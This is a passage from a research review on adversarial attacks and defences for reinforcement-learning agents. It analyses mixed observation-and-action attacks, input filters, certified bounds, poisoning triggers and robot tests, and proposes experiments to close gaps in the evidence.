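The columns differ from Wu and colleagues' families. The adversarial training column includes what they call "competitive training", and there is no column for distillation because it has defended classifiers poorly against strong attacks.

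Input filtering does not help against a push or a worn motor, because these leave the observations accurate. Against game opponents, it has worked only in Gleave and colleagues' test, where the adversary was hidden from the victim. Certification has the same mark in the first two rows because a proof covers every attack within its limit, regardless of how the attacker computes the attack.

Adversarial training has the most evidence, but much of it comes from agents that faced the same kind of attack in training and testing.

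### A gap that recently began to close: mixed attacks

An adversary that falsifies observations and disturbs actions alters both components at once, so it fits no cell of the first table. Erdem and Üre (2025), in *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents against one. Each step runs as follows:

1. The adversary sees the true state $s_t$ and picks two disturbances, $u_t$ for the observation and $v_t$ for the action, each between −1 and 1.
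2. The agent sees $\tilde s_t = s_t(1 + \kappa u_t)$ and chooses action $a_t$.
3. The environment carries out $\tilde a_t = a_t + \eta v_t$.
4. The adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward.

Setting $\kappa = 0$ leaves an action attack, and setting $\eta = 0$ leaves an observation attack. The adversary doesn't need the agent's parameters.

The observation disturbance multiplies each reading, so it can't change a reading of zero, and at the strengths tested it can't change any reading's sign. If a pole's lean is 0.02, a 5% disturbance can shift the reading to 0.019 or 0.021, but an additive disturbance of up to 0.05 could make the pole appear to lean the other way. Erdem and Üre chose multiplication to imitate faults in a sensor's scale, so their results provide little evidence about constant offsets.

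#### Linking the two disturbances

A simple mixed adversary outputs one vector and splits it into an observation disturbance and an action disturbance. Erdem and Üre found that it relied mainly on false observations. Their method, ASA-PPO, gives the adversary's network two output branches and feeds the observation disturbance into the branch that chooses the action disturbance, so that choice can take account of what the agent is about to see.

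Schott and colleagues describe the result as learning to distribute a shared budget, but the formulas give each disturbance its own limit, so using one in full does not reduce how much of the other is allowed. Both adversaries also see the same state and can apply the same disturbances. With perfect training they would be equally harmful, so any advantage of ASA-PPO must come from easier learning.

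A looser limit on policy updates may also contribute. PPO limits each update using the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. ASA-PPO averages the log-probabilities of the two branches instead of adding them, which gives the square root of the usual ratio, so the same limit allows larger changes. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of the linked branches.

#### What the experiments found

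The three tasks were swinging a pendulum upright, spinning an object with a robot finger, and making a simulated cheetah run. Training took 100 or 200 million steps. In the main comparison, $\eta$ and $\kappa$ were both 0.05 for the first two tasks and 0.10 for the cheetah. Each table cell gives the clean return, then the return under the ASA-PPO adversary, averaged over 20 episodes.

| Agent trained against | Pendulum | Finger | Cheetah |
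|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on both | 760 / 193 | 873 / 15 | 827 / 518 |
| Learned action attack | 930 / 793 | 917 / 17 | 921 / 880 |
| Learned observation attack | 929 / 441 | 975 / 12 | 909 / 720 |
| ASA-PPO's mixed attack | 932 / 922 | 886 / 798 | 908 / 915 |

Training against a single kind of attack failed completely on the finger task. The ASA-PPO agent kept most of its return on all three tasks, but its clean return on the finger task was about 5% lower than that of ordinary PPO.

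But the ASA-PPO agent faced the kind of adversary it had trained with, and the other agents did not. The informative comparison would be with an agent trained against the simple mixed adversary, and the paper tests that agent only against the simple adversary. It never shows the ASA-PPO agent under the simple adversary either. The evidence for linking the branches comes instead from tests with a single kind of attack:

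| Agent trained against | Pendulum, action / observation attack | Finger | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mixed attack | 921 / 679 | 817 / 806 | 855 / 833 |
| ASA-PPO's mixed attack | 922 / 932 | 875 / 833 | 890 / 868 |

The ASA-PPO agent does better in five comparisons and ties in the sixth. Its largest lead is on the pendulum under observation attacks, where the other agent's standard deviation of 401 suggests that it failed outright in about five of the 20 episodes in that cell.

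Neither mixed adversary consistently finds the worst case. On the pendulum, the agent trained against action attacks scored 197 under the simple adversary and 793 under ASA-PPO's, while the agent trained against observation attacks scored 913 and 441. The two adversaries rank the agents differently, so a designer who tested with only one could pick the wrong agent.

Erdem and Üre also changed the robots' mass and damping to between a quarter and twice their normal values. At the extremes, agents trained on mixed attacks lost more return than those trained on a single kind. This suggests that resistance to disturbed actions may not carry over to a changed body. Erdem's doctoral thesis on the method, *Balancing Mixed Adversarial Perturbations* (2025), uses the same three tasks, so it isn't an independent replication.

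To determine whether ASA-PPO is better, an experimenter would freeze both kinds of mixed-trained agent, train new adversaries of both designs against each, and repeat the test with an additive limit on the observations.

### Learned attacks on filtered agents

Mohan and colleagues tested their filters only against gradient attacks. Their library doesn't pass the filter to the attack, so anyone testing a learned attack would have to train it outside the library and then load the trained network.

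That training needs no new method. The adversary in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* only has to run the agent, so an experimenter can attack the filter and agent as a single system, even when the filter uses rounding, which blocks gradients. The adversary needs a memory, because the moving average depends on the last three observations and the median filter on the last five.

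Six agents and eight filter conditions make 48 pairs. With 50 attackers per pair, the experiment would require training 2,400 attackers, which would take about 1,100 CPU-hours at the CPU time per learned adversary given earlier. The moving average on LunarLander is the most important result to check because it is the clearest success among the filters so far.

### Certified bounds for disturbed actions

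Guarantees on an agent's return under changed dynamics exist only for problems with few enough states to list in a table. The certificates described earlier for deep agents cover only false observations or poisoned data.

Kumar and colleagues' certificate for attacks on observations should also work for attacks on actions. If the motors add normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every command, and the adversary has to choose its disturbance before the noise is drawn, the disturbance shifts the noise on the commands just as it would shift noise on observations. The same formula would then apply, with $B$ as the adversary's total $L_2$ budget for disturbing commands.

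The guarantee would cover only small attacks. With commands between −1 and 1 and $\sigma = B = 0.2$, a probability of 99% falls to a guaranteed 91%. Spread evenly over 1,000 steps, the budget $B$ shifts one motor's command by about 0.006 per step. Tessler and colleagues' blended actions, at $\alpha = 0.1$, can shift it by 0.2 per step, about 30 times as much.

The experiment would compute this bound for a standard robot task, train action attackers with the same total budget, and report the bound alongside the agent's performance under attack. If performance under the best attack is still far above the bound, either the bound is loose for that task or the attackers are weak. Training more attackers would help tell which.

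### Attacks the agent did not train on

This gap has narrowed. Erdem and Üre used observation attacks to test agents trained on action attacks, and the reverse. With few exceptions, the return fell. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe* reports that black-box attacks defeat robustly trained policies, and that ordinary policies withstand natural changes to the input better than robustly trained ones do. Korkmaz's earlier tests gave more mixed results, so the general claim needs evidence from more than image changes in a few games.

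A leave-one-out design would directly measure how much return an agent loses when its training omits one family of disturbances. The experimenter picks five families, for example gradient attacks on observations, learned attacks on observations, disturbed actions, pushes and changed masses. One agent trains on all five, and five more each train on a different set of four. New attackers from the omitted family then test both the agent that missed it and the agent that trained on all five, and the difference in their returns is the loss. With ten training runs for each kind of agent, plus ten for an ordinary one, the design needs 70 agents per task.

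### Poisoned training followed by a test-time attack

Four agents would be enough for a first test of whether robust training weakens a planted trigger. Two would be trained normally and two with a robustness penalty, with one agent in each pair trained on clean data and the other on poisoned data. The experimenter would show all four the trigger, then attack them with PA-AD.

The trigger's size should vary from half the perturbation limit to several times that limit. If the penalty weakens only triggers within the limit, designers can't rely on it as a defence against poisoning. The PA-AD test would show whether a planted trigger also makes an agent easier to mislead in other ways.

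### Teams of agents and fixed datasets

Standen and colleagues' 2025 survey already covers attacks on teams of agents at length. *A Robust Mean-Field Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Perturbations on Agent States* adds a penalty to team training for differences between agents' actions on clean and attacked states. In *SAJA*, Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) attack a team's states and actions together, and say that earlier work attacked only one or the other.

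Defences against such joint attacks still need study. An experiment could train one team with the penalty and another against a mixed adversary, then test both against new adversaries that disturb one member, two members and so on. It would need a control in which the attacked members act at random, since only damage beyond that level would show that the attack was well designed.

For agents that learn from fixed datasets, the attacks described earlier mostly corrupt the data. Test-time attacks on these agents deserve more study because the usual defence, adversarial training, is hard to apply. It requires data on where disturbed decisions lead, which a fixed dataset can't provide. Regularisation can work from recorded observations alone, so it is the natural defence to try. An experiment could add the smoothness penalty to a standard offline algorithm, then attack the trained agent in a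 simulator with Robust Sarsa and a learned adversary. It should also check whether the penalty favours actions the dataset hardly covers, since their estimated values are unreliable.

### Physical systems

Nearly all the results so far come from simulators and games, with exceptions such as Rathbun and colleagues' demonstrations on two robots. Erdem and Üre's adversary relies on a simulator and on seeing the true state, which someone attacking a real machine may be unable to measure.

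A useful first experiment would intercept the sensor readings of an inexpensive walking robot. The adversary would train in simulation and see only the robot's own sensor readings. The experimenter would test an ordinary agent and a robust one, each under no attack, random noise of the same size as the attack, and the learned attack. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 10% and a 30% fall rate requires about 60 runs per condition, or about 360 runs across the six conditions. The random-noise condition matters most for interpretation because, if noise makes the robot fall as often as the learned attack does, the attack has not transferred from simulation and the test does not measure resistance to a real adversary.
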